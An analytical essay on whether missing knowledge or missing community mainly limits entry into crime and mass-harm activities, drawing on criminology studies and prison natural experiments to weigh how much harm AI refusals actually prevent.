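# Whether Knowledge or Community Limits Entry into Harmful Activities, and How Much Weight AI Refusals Deserve

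## What it means for knowledge or community to be the bottleneck

People who might commit serious harm may be held back by a lack of knowledge, meaning that they don't know how to do it or can't put what they know into practice. They may also be held back by a lack of community, meaning that they have nobody around them who makes the act seem justified and worth the trouble. The bottleneck is whichever limit, if eased, would most increase the number of people who carry out the act. It may differ between activities, since almost anyone knows how to shoplift but very few people could build a nuclear weapon, even if their friends approved.

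AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests. A refusal withholds information or advice, so how much harm it prevents depends on whether the person lacked that information or advice. It withholds nothing new from someone who already has the instructions but lacks the nerve to use them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists whether the information is already freely available as one of the factors to weigh, since an answer matters less if it is. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* states the aim of "maintaining the barrier to harmful information" and describes access to laboratories and materials as a further barrier, though not an absolute one. Both companies assume that missing information holds back at least some people, but how many, and from which acts, is an empirical question.

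### Knowledge, skill and company

Knowledge can be explicit or tacit, and the two kinds spread in different ways. Explicit knowledge is what one person can write down and another can follow. Tacit knowledge, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, is practical skill and judgement that people gain by doing something or by working beside others who do it. They can put it into words only partly, if at all, as with riding a bicycle. A chatbot may be able to pass on some tacit knowledge, even though it produces text. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, notes that AI models can often work out what went wrong in a laboratory experiment from an image of it, which is part of what a teacher at the next bench does. In views collected by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), experts named tacit knowledge as one reason AI's contribution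 to laboratory work is hard to measure.

On the community side, a mentor is an experienced person who teaches and corrects a newcomer and introduces them to others. Subcultural identity means seeing oneself as a member of a group that approves of the harmful activity. Newcomers often gain both at once, and the criminologist Edwin Sutherland theorized that people learn the techniques of crime and its justifications from the same companions.

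Uplift is how much better a person performs a task with an AI model than with the internet alone. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the think tank CSIS, draws it as a ladder. Every actor starts with some rungs in place and AI adds a few more, but the ladder may still not reach the harm. People disagree about the baseline. OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological capability compares a novice using the model with one using the tools of 2021 (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*). *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) starts from an attacker who makes little or no use of AI. A model could show large uplift against either baseline and still add almost nothing to what the same person could get from a rival chatbot.

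Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It is separate from message filters, account monitoring and limits on who gets access. In its document, Anthropic tells Claude that it is not the only safeguard.

Entry means moving from interest in a harmful activity to taking part in it. Competence, or becoming good at it, comes later and may depend on different things. In *Mentors and Criminal Achievement*, Morselli, Tremblay and McCarthy (2006) interviewed 268 men in five federal prisons in Quebec. Of these, 39 percent said that a mentor had introduced them into a criminal environment, which bears on entry. Having a mentor was also associated with larger criminal gains and lower costs, which bears on competence. Neither finding shows what the men would have done without a mentor. Everyone in the sample had already entered, so it leaves out anyone who wanted to but found no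 one to show him how, and most of the men entered without a mentor's introduction. It is also unclear how much mentors teach. Half of the 28 offenders in *The Intangible Benefits of Criminal Mentorship* (2022) reported a mentor, but many of those relationships provided less tangible benefits rather than direct support in committing crimes.

The distinction matters for AI because a tool can increase harm without drawing new people into crime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates "efficacy uplift" (attacks succeed more often), "volume uplift" (attackers launch more of them) and "target uplift" (attackers can go after bigger and better defended victims). Existing criminals could benefit from all three while the number of criminals stayed the same.

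### Four factors multiplied together

A simple model makes the question about entry more exact:

completed harms = people interested × share willing × share who persist × share able

Each share applies to the people left over from the step before. Suppose that 10,000 people take an interest in some act in a given year. One percent of them are willing to go through with it, which leaves 100. A tenth of those keep at it long enough to have a chance, which leaves 10, and 5 percent of the 10 are able to bring it off:

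10,000 × 1% × 10% × 5% = 0.5

That is half a completed harm a year, or one every two years. All of these numbers are invented.

Risk analysts use more detailed versions. Righetti's has six factors: the number of actors with the necessary education and money, their success rate in the laboratory, their success rate in real operating conditions, the share of those actors who would aim to carry out an attack, the chance that an attack escalates, and the damage if it does. Murray and colleagues multiply the number of actors by the attempts per actor, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

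Interest and willingness need separate places in the chain because few interested people become willing. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko estimate, in START's *Understanding Political Radicalization*, that "99 percent of those with radical ideas never act". They add that many people join in radical action without holding radical ideas, for instance because someone they love belongs to the group or because they want to escape a bad situation. Moskalenko and McCauley (2021) also point to terrorists who had never been activists. These cases fit poorly with the model, which starts with a pool of interested people and can only shrink it, while a group that recruits someone with no prior interest enlarges the pool.

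Doubling any one factor doubles the answer from 0.5 to 1, whether 2 percent are willing instead of 1, 10 percent are able instead of 5, or 20 percent persist instead of 10. It is therefore a mistake to call the smallest share the bottleneck. The factors differ in how far each can still rise. Ability, at 5 percent, can rise at most twentyfold, and persistence, at 10 percent, at most tenfold. Willingness could in principle rise a hundredfold, but nobody thinks that any forum or chatbot could make every curious person willing, so the useful figure is how far a realistic change would move each factor.

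If a helpful AI model raised the share of persistent people able to carry out the act from 5 to 20 percent (again, invented figures), completed harms would rise from 0.5 to 2 a year, and a refusal that fully withheld the help would prevent 1.5. If 60 percent could already manage the act unaided, as is roughly true of shoplifting, even the best teacher could not double the total. The benefit of refusing also depends on factors that refusing doesn't change. If the willing share were a tenth as large, the same refusal would prevent 0.15 harms instead of 1.5. Knowledge and community each make the other more dangerous, so the harm can't be divided into a share due to each.

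The factors also interact. Whether someone persists to the end depends on how long the task takes as well as on motivation. Righetti estimated how long would-be attackers keep going, using past plots, a survey of experts and forecasters and, as a sanity check, data on diets and gym memberships. Of those who put in one month, about 32 percent would last three months and 8 percent a year. On those figures, help that cut a year's work to three months would quadruple the share who persist long enough, even if nobody became more motivated. The ranges are wide (2 to 30 percent for the full year), so the fourfold figure is only a rough guide. Righetti also concludes from the same estimates that to raise the overall success rate much, AI would have to help people succeed who would otherwise stop after three to six months, since most novices fall in that range.

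### When only the scarcest thing counts

The economist Jack Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) describes a different way for contributions to combine. Under its weakest-link rule for public goods, the total equals the smallest single contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Suppose the same rule applies to a would-be attacker who scores 8 out of 10 for explicit knowledge, 3 for practical skill and 6 for resolve. His overall score is 3. Perfect instructions would raise his knowledge to 10 but leave his overall score at 3. Practice that raised his skill to 6 would bring his overall score to 6, and raising it further would take more skill and more resolve.

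How much harm a refusal prevents depends on which of the two models applies. Under the multiplicative model, withholding information that people lack nearly always prevents some harm, even if only a little. Under the weakest-link model, it prevents a great deal if explicit knowledge is the scarcest factor and nothing otherwise.

The models are more alike than they look, however, because the share able is itself the result of a series of steps that must all succeed, which Anterola and colleagues call an AND-gate. The chance of finishing is the product of the chances of passing each step, given success at the earlier ones, so it can never exceed the smallest of them. With three steps at 90, 90 and 2 percent, the chance of finishing is 1.6 percent. Making both easy steps certain lifts it only to 2 percent, while raising the hard step to 10 percent lifts it to 8.1 percent. With three steps at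 30 percent each, making any one of them certain more than triples the chance of finishing. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) reaches a general version of this result for biological risks, finding that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on success. The weakest-link rule is therefore a fair approximation only when the steps differ widely in difficulty.

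Anterola and colleagues divide the path to a biological attack into stages where the barrier is mainly informational and stages where it is mainly physical or tacit, and they observe that existing AI tests concentrate on the informational ones. If the physical and tacit stages are much harder, a model that scores highly on those tests may still give an attacker very little practical help. This is the best argument for sceptics of refusal training, at least for biology, but it fails if AI models also help with the harder stages, for example by coaching people through failures.

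Analysts of AI risk also use "bottleneck" in another sense. According to Murray and colleagues, Rodriguez and colleagues use it for any step that takes at least 10 percent of a cyberattack's total resources. A step can meet that definition without stopping anyone. Murray and colleagues prefer to look at likelihood, which is closer to the question of who gets through.

### What a group can supply at once

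A refusal mainly affects ability, whereas a community can affect every factor in the chain. It draws people in, tells them the act is right, keeps them company through the dull and frightening parts, and introduces them to someone who has done it before. If a group doubles each of the four factors, completed harms go up sixteenfold, while doubling ability alone only doubles them. This arithmetic is the main theoretical reason to suspect that community matters more than information, though it doesn't show how large the effects are. AI might also affect more than one factor, as Righetti leaves open that it might lower costs, strengthen motivation or make a kind of attack more salient.

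*Dark Speculation* (2025) summarises the opposing case made by Holden Karnofsky, who contributed to Anthropic's constitution. He argues that very few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one, and that AI could give the necessary skills to those who want to. In the model, this means that ability is far lower among the willing than among people in general with the same schooling, so it could rise a lot. I think his premise that few people have both the knowledge and the desire is stronger than his claim about what AI could do.

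Few people have both a wish to do harm and years of laboratory training, and whether a chatbot can substitute for that training is disputed. A group can make up for a lack of training by recruiting someone who already has the skill.

### Average offenders and rare ones

Most of the worry about AI concerns very rare offences, which criminologists know less about than common ones. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* draws on earlier estimates for chemical and biological terrorism, in which an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. Each tenfold step up in deaths therefore adds about three times as many expected deaths as the step below it. If this pattern holds, the rarest events account for most of the expected harm. That is very uncertain, because the largest events are so few, and the article calls its own extrapolation "naive".

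An accurate average can therefore mislead. Imagine 1,000 offenders, of whom 999 learned from friends and each do one unit of harm, while the last learned alone from a screen and does 1,000 units. A survey would correctly report that 99.9 percent of offenders learned from friends, but the one who learned alone would have done about half of the harm.

Who that exception might be is also debatable. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, a powerful actor is the most likely perpetrator of a biological event, even though weak actors are far more numerous, because a long chain of steps filters out the weak ones. If the chain is shortened, weak actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators. Righetti counts over a hundred times as many people with science degrees as with doctorates in laboratory biology, and concludes that future risk could depend heavily on how much AI helps people with less expertise.

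To account for rare harmful users, Anthropic has Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best policy for all of them. If the question is which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, most senders are curious or careful and the answer is easy to find, so Claude should give it as safety information. Other tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million could use them to harm others. This approach is sensible but incomplete, because whether a refusal prevents harm also depends on what that one user lacks. If the model could add nothing to what he already has, refusing prevents no harm and still deprives the other 999,999 users of help, and Anthropic accepts that unhelpful answers have real downsides.

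Different kinds of evidence cover different parts of the path into harmful activities. Surveys of offenders show who had criminal friends, but don't reliably show whether the friends came before the crime. Natural experiments are better at isolating causes, but most of them concern ordinary crime. Terrorist case files cover the rare people who matter most, but only those who acted or got caught. Forum studies record what members ask for and give one another, but reveal little about what they do afterward. Weapons histories cover groups that were highly motivated and often had money, so they are a good test of whether lack of skill held people back. Controlled trials with AI models measure ability in volunteers who have no wish to hurt anyone. Real cases involving chatbots include people who did want to cause harm, but don't show what the same person could have done unaided.

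## Differential association and the surveys that tested it

Edwin Sutherland, an American sociologist, developed differential association theory to explain why one person takes up crime and another doesn't. He published the final version in 1947, in his textbook *Principles of Criminology*. According to KPU's *Learning Theories*, a chapter in a Canadian university textbook, he wanted to refute the claim that people inherit criminality, and he looked for the cause in small groups instead. His theory consists of nine propositions, which in shortened form are:

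1. People learn criminal behaviour.
2. They learn it by communicating with other people, through gestures as well as words.
3. Most of the learning that matters happens among people who are close to one another.
4. They learn techniques for committing the crime, and they also learn motives, rationalisations and attitudes.
5. The motives come from "definitions", meaning attitudes that present breaking a law as acceptable or unacceptable.
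6. A person becomes delinquent when definitions in favour of breaking the law outweigh those against it.
7. Associations vary in frequency, duration, priority and intensity.
8. Learning crime works in the same way as learning anything else.
9. General needs, such as the need for money, don't explain crime, because law-abiding people have them too.

The fourth proposition covers both knowledge and community. Loughran, Nguyen and colleagues (2013), in *The Returns to Criminal Capital*, quote Sutherland's remark that the techniques are "sometimes very simple", but Sutherland did little more with them. His causal claim, in the fifth and sixth propositions, concerns only definitions. People offend because the attitudes they have learned favour it. They also learn techniques, but in his account these do not help determine who offends. This is reasonable for shoplifting but much less convincing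 for safe-breaking, which plenty of people might be willing to try and few could manage.

Sutherland used the seventh proposition to explain why some companions matter more than others. Frequency is how often a person meets an influence, and duration is how long the contact lasts. Priority is how early in life it began, and intensity covers the prestige of the other person and the strength of feeling between them. If a boy admires an older brother who steals, and has shared a bedroom with him since infancy, the brother would rank high on all four. Sutherland thought a complete theory would turn these qualities into numbers and weigh influences for and against crime as a ratio, but he admitted the formula would be extremely difficult to write. A researcher would have to count every remark for and against theft that someone had heard since childhood. Survey researchers ask an easier question,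 usually how many of the respondent's friends break the law.

In his comments on the third proposition, Sutherland wrote that films and newspapers play a relatively unimportant part in starting people on crime. If he was right, written instructions or propaganda would turn few readers into offenders. It is unclear whether he would have grouped chatbots with newspapers or with friends, because chatbots, unlike the media he was writing about, can reply, and some people talk to one every day.

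### How professional thieves took on newcomers

Ten years before the final version of the theory, Sutherland annotated the memoir of a thief known as Chic Conwell. *The Professional Thief* (Conwell and Sutherland, 1937) describes the working lives of pickpockets, shoplifters and confidence men, whom *Time*'s reviewer called a "tight guild". *Structures and Careers in Burglary* (Shover, 1972) reproduces Sutherland's explanation of how the teaching usually began. A man loses his job, needs money or gets caught stealing as an amateur. If he is already friendly with professional thieves, he may ask them for work, or they may offer him a small part in a theft. They then explain the general idea of the scheme and what he has to do.

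The friendship came before the lesson, which was partly explicit knowledge that the thieves passed on in words. Conwell's book later made much of that knowledge public, but its readers still had no partners, no standing among thieves and no access to "the fix", the arrangements with officials that kept professionals out of prison. Inciardi (1984), in *Professional Theft*, suggests that "professional thief" is a label that such thieves give one another by their own criteria. That makes part of the argument circular, because if membership depends on acceptance by other thieves, nobody can become a member without it.

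Shover avoided some of this circularity in a study of burglars. He read 34 biographies and autobiographies, mostly of burglars, interviewed 47 imprisoned burglars in Illinois and nine men outside prison, and gave questionnaires to 88 more prisoners. He counted a man as a "good burglar" only if he had made at least $4,000 from a single burglary and had used one of two technically demanding methods. Only ten of the men he interviewed qualified. With rare exceptions, good burglars had learned by stealing alongside others who were already good at it.

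Shover described four problems that an ambitious burglar faces. Few people besides burglars and those in the security trade have the necessary skills. The work usually takes at least two people. The burglar needs to know beforehand that a building holds something worth stealing, and afterwards he needs a buyer who will keep quiet. A perfect manual could teach technique, but it couldn't supply a trustworthy partner, a tip about a particular building or a discreet buyer.

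Established thieves were also selective about whom they taught. A newcomer needed a reputation for toughness or for keeping his mouth shut, which he might earn in his neighbourhood, in a bar where thieves drank, or in prison. The men who found teachers were therefore already unusual, and some of their later success may have come from the qualities that got them accepted.

Shover cites earlier research on systematic cheque forgers and armed robbers, who worked much more independently than burglars and didn't rely on teachers to advance. He notes that knowledge of forgery was far more widespread than knowledge of sophisticated burglary. Even within burglary, the need for teachers depended on ambition. One of his interview questions concerned a man who had kicked in a door and taken $35, which required no training. Shover's evidence shows that a single crime can have an easy version open to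 anyone and a lucrative version that depends on connections. He acknowledges that he used whatever samples he could get, so we can't tell from them how common each route was.

### What later theorists changed

Sutherland wrote more about how people come to favour stealing than about people who favour it but can find nobody to teach them. Richard Cloward and Lloyd Ohlin addressed this gap in *Delinquency and Opportunity* (1960). Many sociologists then believed that young people turned to crime when they couldn't get ahead lawfully. Cloward and Ohlin objected that crime has its own barriers to entry. A boy who wants to be a professional thief needs a place to learn the role and a chance to perform it, and both depend heavily on where he lives. Some neighbourhoods have established adult criminals who take an interest in the young. Where there were none, Cloward and Ohlin expected frustrated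 boys to form fighting gangs, and many who failed at both theft and fighting to retreat into drugs.

This is the closest that classical criminology comes to addressing bottlenecks, and on their account a lack of teachers and partners holds willing people back. It also implies that people who can't commit one crime may commit another. A boy who fails to become a thief and joins a fighting gang has switched from a skilled crime to an unskilled one, which may well be worse for his neighbours. The switch looks better when the skilled crime is a mass-casualty attack, because someone who abandons a complicated weapon for a knife can still kill, but probably far fewer people.

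Gresham Sykes and David Matza disputed a different part of the theory. In *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957), they doubted that most delinquents belong to groups whose values are the reverse of ordinary morality. They argued that delinquents often feel guilt and often respect honest people, but learn excuses that let them set the rules aside on particular occasions. They listed five: the offender says that he couldn't help it, that nobody was really hurt, that the victim deserved it, that his accusers are hypocrites, or that he owed it to his friends.

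If Sykes and Matza were right, a would-be offender may need much less of a community than Sutherland supposed. People commonly use the excuses they described for speeding or cheating on taxes, and someone could come up with one alone. Killing strangers seems harder to excuse, so group approval may matter more for more serious acts, but Sykes and Matza were writing about juvenile delinquents and their argument doesn't settle this.

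Sutherland had left vague how the learning works. In 1966 Robert Burgess and Ronald Akers tried to explain it by restating his theory in terms of behavioural psychology, which holds that people repeat acts that bring rewards and drop acts that bring punishment. Akers later developed this into social learning theory, whose four main parts are differential association, definitions, differential reinforcement (the balance of rewards and punishments) and imitation. He expected imitation to matter more for a first attempt than for continuing, which would make it especially relevant to entry.

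Burgess and Akers also allowed that people can learn crime outside social situations, because the act itself may be rewarding. A boy who steals alone and enjoys the proceeds, for example, learns that stealing is rewarding without anyone teaching him. Sutherland's version did little to explain this kind of learning by trial and error.

### Whether most crime needs teaching at all

Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi rejected the whole approach in *A General Theory of Crime* (1990). They began by noting that most crimes take a few minutes, happen close to home, need little planning or skill, and bring small, immediate gains. Nobody needs lessons to hit someone or take an unlocked bicycle. On this view, offenders share low self-control, which Gottfredson and Hirschi traced mainly to ineffective upbringing and thought fairly stable after childhood. Having delinquent friends is then a symptom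 of low self-control, since impulsive people end up in each other's company.

Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck had reached a similar view of friendship decades earlier. For *Unraveling Juvenile Delinquency* (1950) they compared 500 delinquent boys in the Boston area with 500 non-delinquent boys matched for age, intelligence, ethnic background and type of neighbourhood. The delinquent boys overwhelmingly had delinquent friends, and the others mostly didn't. But many of the delinquents had begun misbehaving before the age at which boys usually join gangs, and the Gluecks concluded that delinquent boys seek out friends like themselves.

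If the self-control theory is right, neither knowledge nor community limits entry into ordinary crime, because almost everyone has the knowledge and impulsive people supply their own motive. The evidence on this is mixed. McCarthy and Hagan (1995), in *Getting into Street Crime*, studied 390 homeless young people and found that drug selling, theft and prostitution all increased with exposure to tutors. They took this as a reason to doubt that crime is crude, impulsive and easy. Loughran and colleagues describe an experiment in which active burglars looked at photographs of houses and recalled more about them than a control group did. Burglars evidently have some expertise, but they may have acquired it by burgling, in which case lacking it did not keep them from starting.

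Self-control and social ties may both matter. In *Délinquance, performance et capital social*, Morselli and Tremblay (2004) studied imprisoned offenders and found that low self-control and the structure of a man's network each independently helped explain his criminal earnings. But earnings measure competence, whereas Gottfredson and Hirschi were mainly explaining who offends at all.

Their argument has quite different implications for harms that take months of work. On their account, the people who commit most ordinary crime are the least able to stick at a long project. Low self-control would raise the number of people willing to do something violent on a given day, but reduce the share who persist with anything complicated. So although their theory makes skill nearly irrelevant to bicycle theft, it gives no reason to think skill is irrelevant to building a weapon.

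### What the surveys found

Hundreds of surveys have measured some part of social learning theory. *Empirical Status of Social Learning Theory* (Pratt, Cullen and colleagues, 2010) pooled more than 120 studies published up to 2003 and expressed the results as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The average correlation was a little over 0.2 for differential association and for definitions, and about 0.1 for differential reinforcement and for imitation.

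Pratt and colleagues describe the first pair of relationships as quite strong, by the standards of criminology, and the second as modest at best. Suppose that half the people in a group offend and half have delinquent friends. With a correlation of 0.2, 60 percent of those with delinquent friends would offend, against 40 percent of the rest. At 0.1, the figures would be 55 and 45 percent. Friends are among the best predictors in criminology, but they leave most of the difference in offending between people unexplained. Rowan and McGuire, in *Research in Learning Theories*, report that the effect of deviant associations was about as large as that of self-control, so the meta-analysis doesn't settle the dispute between Sutherland and his main critics.

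The weak result for imitation is poor evidence that learning how to commit a crime matters less than learning to approve of it. Researchers usually measure imitation by asking respondents whether they have seen people they admire commit the act, not whether anyone taught them how. None of the four components measures technique directly. Many of the pooled studies also concerned teenage drinking, smoking or marijuana use, which require hardly any technique, so those studies could not show whether a lack of technical knowledge keeps people from committing other acts.

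McCarthy (1996), in *The attitudes and actions of others*, argued that researchers had reduced Sutherland's theory to attitudes and motives, although Sutherland was equally concerned with instruction in criminal methods. To test whether instruction mattered, McCarthy modelled drug selling and theft among homeless youths, first using their deviant associations, attitudes and desires. Adding a measure of tutelage improved the model for both crimes. Two young people with similar friends and attitudes could therefore differ in how much they offended, depending on whether someone had shown them how.

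McCarthy's result is the most direct survey evidence that technique matters separately from approval, but it comes from one unusual population. Homeless young people need money urgently and spend a lot of time near others who sell drugs, so many may already have had the motive and the contacts, and differed only in whether they had received instruction.

Pratt and colleagues also found that effect sizes, except those for imitation, varied significantly with study design and with the other variables in the model. They included only published work, which could inflate the averages if journals turn down null results, though they argue that this risk is small. A more serious problem is that a correlation between friends can be interpreted in more than one way.

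### Selection, influence and mistaken reports

Friends may resemble each other because one changed the other, or because they chose each other for being alike. The usual names for these explanations are influence and selection, and a survey carried out at a single moment can't separate them. Imagine a school of 100 pupils in which 20 shoplift, and 15 of those 20 have a friend who shoplifts. Perhaps all 20 would have stolen anyway and then found one another. Or perhaps ten of them began only because a friend did. Separating the friends early enough would prevent no shoplifting in the first school and half of it in the second, yet pupils in both schools would fill in the questionnaire identically. (The figures are invented.)

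A shared cause can produce the same pattern. If parents on one street leave their children unsupervised, the children may spend time together and also steal, without one causing the other. Also, when two boys steal a car together, each reports one theft of his own and one delinquent friend, so a single event appears in the data as both the cause and the effect.

Following people over time helps separate selection from influence. In a 1978 study, Denise Kandel tracked pairs of friends in New York high schools through a school year and found that selection and influence contributed about equally to their similarity. Ross Matsueda and Kathleen Anderson, in *The Dynamics of Delinquent Peers and Delinquent Behavior* (1998), used several rounds of a national survey and allowed for errors in the answers. They found effects in both directions, but a young person's own delinquency had a larger effect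 on his friends' later delinquency than theirs had on his. Neither selection nor influence alone seems to explain why friends are similar, and a simple correlation probably overstates how much crime would disappear if offenders lost their friends.

Changes in adult life suggest that associates do influence offending. Rowan and McGuire describe Mark Warr's finding that married people spend less time with friends and so have fewer delinquent associates. They also cite research by John Wright and Francis Cullen in which employment reduced offending partly because co-workers disapproved of crime. Selection could still explain some of this, since people who are ready to give up crime may be more likely to marry or keep a job. Both findings also concern leaving crime, and the associates who keep someone offending may not be the reason he started.

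The answers are also unreliable, because most surveys ask respondents what their friends do instead of asking the friends. People see only part of their friends' behaviour and tend to assume the rest resembles their own, so a boy who steals will overestimate how many of his friends steal. This creates a correlation even if friends have no influence. Dana Haynie and Wayne Osgood avoided this problem in *Reconsidering Peers and Delinquency* (2005) by using a national survey in which the friends reported their own behaviour. They found that delinquent friends still had an influence, but a considerably more modest one than earlier research had suggested. Time spent hanging around with friends and no adults also went with more delinquency, whether or not the friends were delinquent, which fits an explanation based on opportunity better than one based on learned attitudes.

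Collecting reports from the friends themselves does not rule out selection, in which people choose friends who already behave as they do. The cleanest solution is to study people whose companions are assigned roughly at random, as happens with some college roommates and some prisoners.

### What mentors change

Studying mentors tests Sutherland's theory more specifically than studying friends, because a mentor teaches. McCarthy and Hagan combined the theory with research on social networks. In their account, a young person who becomes embedded in a criminal network meets potential tutors, who can pass on "criminal capital", meaning skills and attitudes that help in committing crimes successfully. Their data on 390 homeless young people fitted this sequence. The link between tutelage and crime remained after they controlled for home and school experiences, time at risk, hardship on the street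 and earlier criminal experience.

Controlling for earlier crime makes the study's result stronger than a simple comparison of people with and without tutors, because it removes at least some of the selection, though not all. Tutors may pick beginners who seem bold or dependable, as Shover's burglars did, and a record of past offences captures those qualities only roughly. The study also measured how much crime the young people committed, which greater tutelage could increase either by drawing in new offenders or by leading existing ones to offend more.

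Hagan and McCarthy (2010) report in *Criminal Embeddedness and Criminal Capital* that criminal opportunities had sizeable direct effects on every type of crime they examined, and partly accounted for the link between nights spent on the street and offending. A tutor in drug selling may explain the work, but he may also provide the drugs and the first customers, which even a clear written guide can't provide.

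Another survey, of about 475 homeless young people in Toronto and Vancouver, shows how common such contacts can be. According to UC Davis, where McCarthy worked, nearly 60 percent had sold drugs at least once since leaving home, and they had an average of 12 drug-selling friends who could teach them. Illegal work brought in about $101 a day, compared with $37 for legal work. The average of 12 could conceal some people with no such friends. Still, most of this group can hardly have lacked someone to learn from, and about four in ten had not sold drugs since leaving home. Only about a tenth specialised in selling. Higher earnings among sellers were associated with specialisation, willingness to work with others, desire for wealth and general competence, so success was not simply a matter of knowing other sellers.

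The ages in the Quebec prison study by Morselli and colleagues bear on whether mentors affect entry into crime as well as earnings from it. Mentors were on average 11.4 years older than the men they taught, and tended to appear when those men were in late adolescence or early adulthood. Offending generally peaks at around 17, so many of the men had probably committed their first offences before they met their mentor. If so, the mentor kept them in crime at an age when most offenders are becoming less involved, or moved them from petty offences into better organised crime.

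That can be squared with the 39 percent who said that a mentor had introduced them into a criminal environment, because a man may shoplift for years before he meets anyone who steals for a living. Measuring any effect on entry would take a comparison group outside prison. Suppose that 39 percent of similar men who never became offenders had also known a willing criminal mentor. Mentors would then have made no visible difference to who entered. If only 4 percent had known one, the odds of having had a mentor would be about fifteen times higher among the prisoners, and the case for an effect on entry would be strong. (Both comparison figures are invented.)

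Studies of criminal earnings have a related weakness. Loughran and colleagues point out that researchers observe illegal wages only for people who earn them, and those people are not a random selection. If a mentor brings in someone hesitant who earns very little, he increases entry but lowers the average earnings of mentored offenders. Judged by earnings alone, he would seem to teach poorly. In a sample of serious adolescent offenders, Loughran and colleagues modelled both who took part in illegal work and what they earned. They found that leaving out participation caused severe bias. After correcting for it, they still found that experience raised illegal wages, with diminishing returns, and that specialists earned more.

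Those returns are evidence that skill pays once someone is already in crime, but mentors provide much besides technique. The offenders interviewed for *The Intangible Benefits of Criminal Mentorship* described career advice, practical skills, partnerships, protection and a better reputation. A chatbot could perhaps offer the advice, but it couldn't vouch for a newcomer to a suspicious buyer. In the kind of burglary Shover described, a newcomer without that introduction would have had trouble selling what he stole.

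## Natural experiments on criminal peers and released information

Prisons are a good place to separate peer influence from selection because inmates don't choose who else is serving time in the same months. Researchers can compare people who went to the same institution but had different peers because they happened to be there at different times. This is a natural experiment, in which chance or an outside decision replaces random assignment by a researcher. The same reasoning applies when information suddenly becomes public. If a lack of knowledge was holding people back, offences should rise soon afterwards, mainly in places where the information is useful.

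Suppose two boys with burglary records go to the same facility, one in spring and one in autumn. A third of the residents happen to be burglars in spring, but only a sixth in autumn. If boys who arrive in spring go on to commit more burglaries, the other residents are the likely reason. Comparing boys in different facilities would be much less convincing, because courts send riskier boys to stricter facilities, so boys with riskier peers were already riskier themselves.

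### Company in custody

In *Building Criminal Capital behind Bars*, Bayer, Hjalmarsson and Pozen (2007) used this design to study 8,216 people aged 17 or under who left juvenile facilities in Florida between July 1997 and June 1999. For each person, they calculated the share of other residents with a record of burglary, car theft or one of eight other offences, weighting residents by how long their stays overlapped with his. They then looked for new charges in the year after release. They also checked whether a person's own background predicted the kind of residents he was held with. It did across different facilities, but hardly at all among people in the same facility at different times, as would be expected if chance determined who was held together.

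Bayer and colleagues found that time among other burglars made burglars more likely to burgle again. When the share of burglars among the other residents was 16 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), the chance of a new burglary charge rose from 13.6 to 16.6 percent. For serious drug offences, a 10-point rise in the share of drug offenders increased the chance of a new charge from 28.5 to 31.6 percent. They found effects of this kind for six of the ten offences they studied.

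Living among burglars didn't make people with no record of burglary significantly more likely to face a burglary charge, and the same was true of the other nine offences. With all ten offences pooled, a 10-point rise in the share of peers with experience of an offence raised the chance of committing it by about 1.1 percentage points among people who had already done so, and by less than a tenth of a point among those who hadn't. Bayer and colleagues suggest one explanation for the difference, which is that offenders specialise, so a tip about burglary is more useful to someone who already burgles.

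Danish prisons show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Damm and Gorinas (2016), in *Prison as a Criminal School*, followed 1,928 people who first went to prison between the ages of 18 and 22. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to young drug offenders raised the chance that someone with a drug record would get a new drug conviction within a year from 15.5 to 15.7 percent. For threats, the corresponding rise was from 3.9 to 4.0 percent. They found no sign that inmates took up offences new to them. The average stay was only 43 days, compared with 168 in the Florida sample, which may be part of the reason the Danish effects are so small. (Damm and Gorinas also note that the Florida study, in its published version, did find one case of peers starting a new kind of offending, for robbery.)

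Two larger studies reached a different conclusion about new offences. Johnsen and Khoury (2024), in *Peer Effects in Prison*, analysed 141,018 prison stays in Norway and found that people jailed for violence or traffic offences were more likely to commit other types of crime after serving time with more experienced inmates. Philippe (2024), in *Building Criminal Networks in Prison*, used records of which cell each of about 191,000 French prisoners occupied. Each additional cellmate with a drug conviction raised the chance of returning to prison for a drug crime within a year by 7.1 percent, and the effect was no stronger for prisoners who already had a drug conviction. Since about 3 percent of the sample returned for drug crimes, this is roughly two extra people per thousand.

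The studies may disagree partly because they defined a new offence differently. Bayer and colleagues used everything on a young person's record, whereas Johnsen and Khoury used only the crime that led to the current sentence. The Norwegian inmates averaged 20 charges in the five years before prison, so a man jailed for dangerous driving who later burgles a house may be returning to burglary. Still, Johnsen and Khoury found that experienced peers affected first-time prisoners more than twice as much as inmates in general, which is hard to explain if peers only strengthen old habits.

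Like the Quebec prisoners, everyone in these studies had already offended or been accused of offending, so the results show at most whether an offender takes up a new type of crime. Peers also had a modest influence compared with the other causes of reoffending. In Norway, 71 percent of inmates faced a new charge within five years, and a one-standard-deviation increase in their peers' experience added only one percentage point. An American study, *Do Cellmates Matter*, found that more experienced cellmates either made no difference to reoffending or discouraged it.

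### Skills, contacts or attitudes

A prisoner might learn techniques from the people around him, meet future partners, or come to share their outlook. Damm and Gorinas tried to separate these explanations by comparing types of crime. They reasoned that peers should matter for every offence if prison strengthens criminal identity, but mainly for offences that need skills and contacts if prison passes those on. They found effects for drug crime but none for weapons offences, and effects for theft and burglary only under some definitions of a peer. In the published version, they report that serving time with other violent offenders made further violence less likely. They conclude in favour of knowledge and networks.

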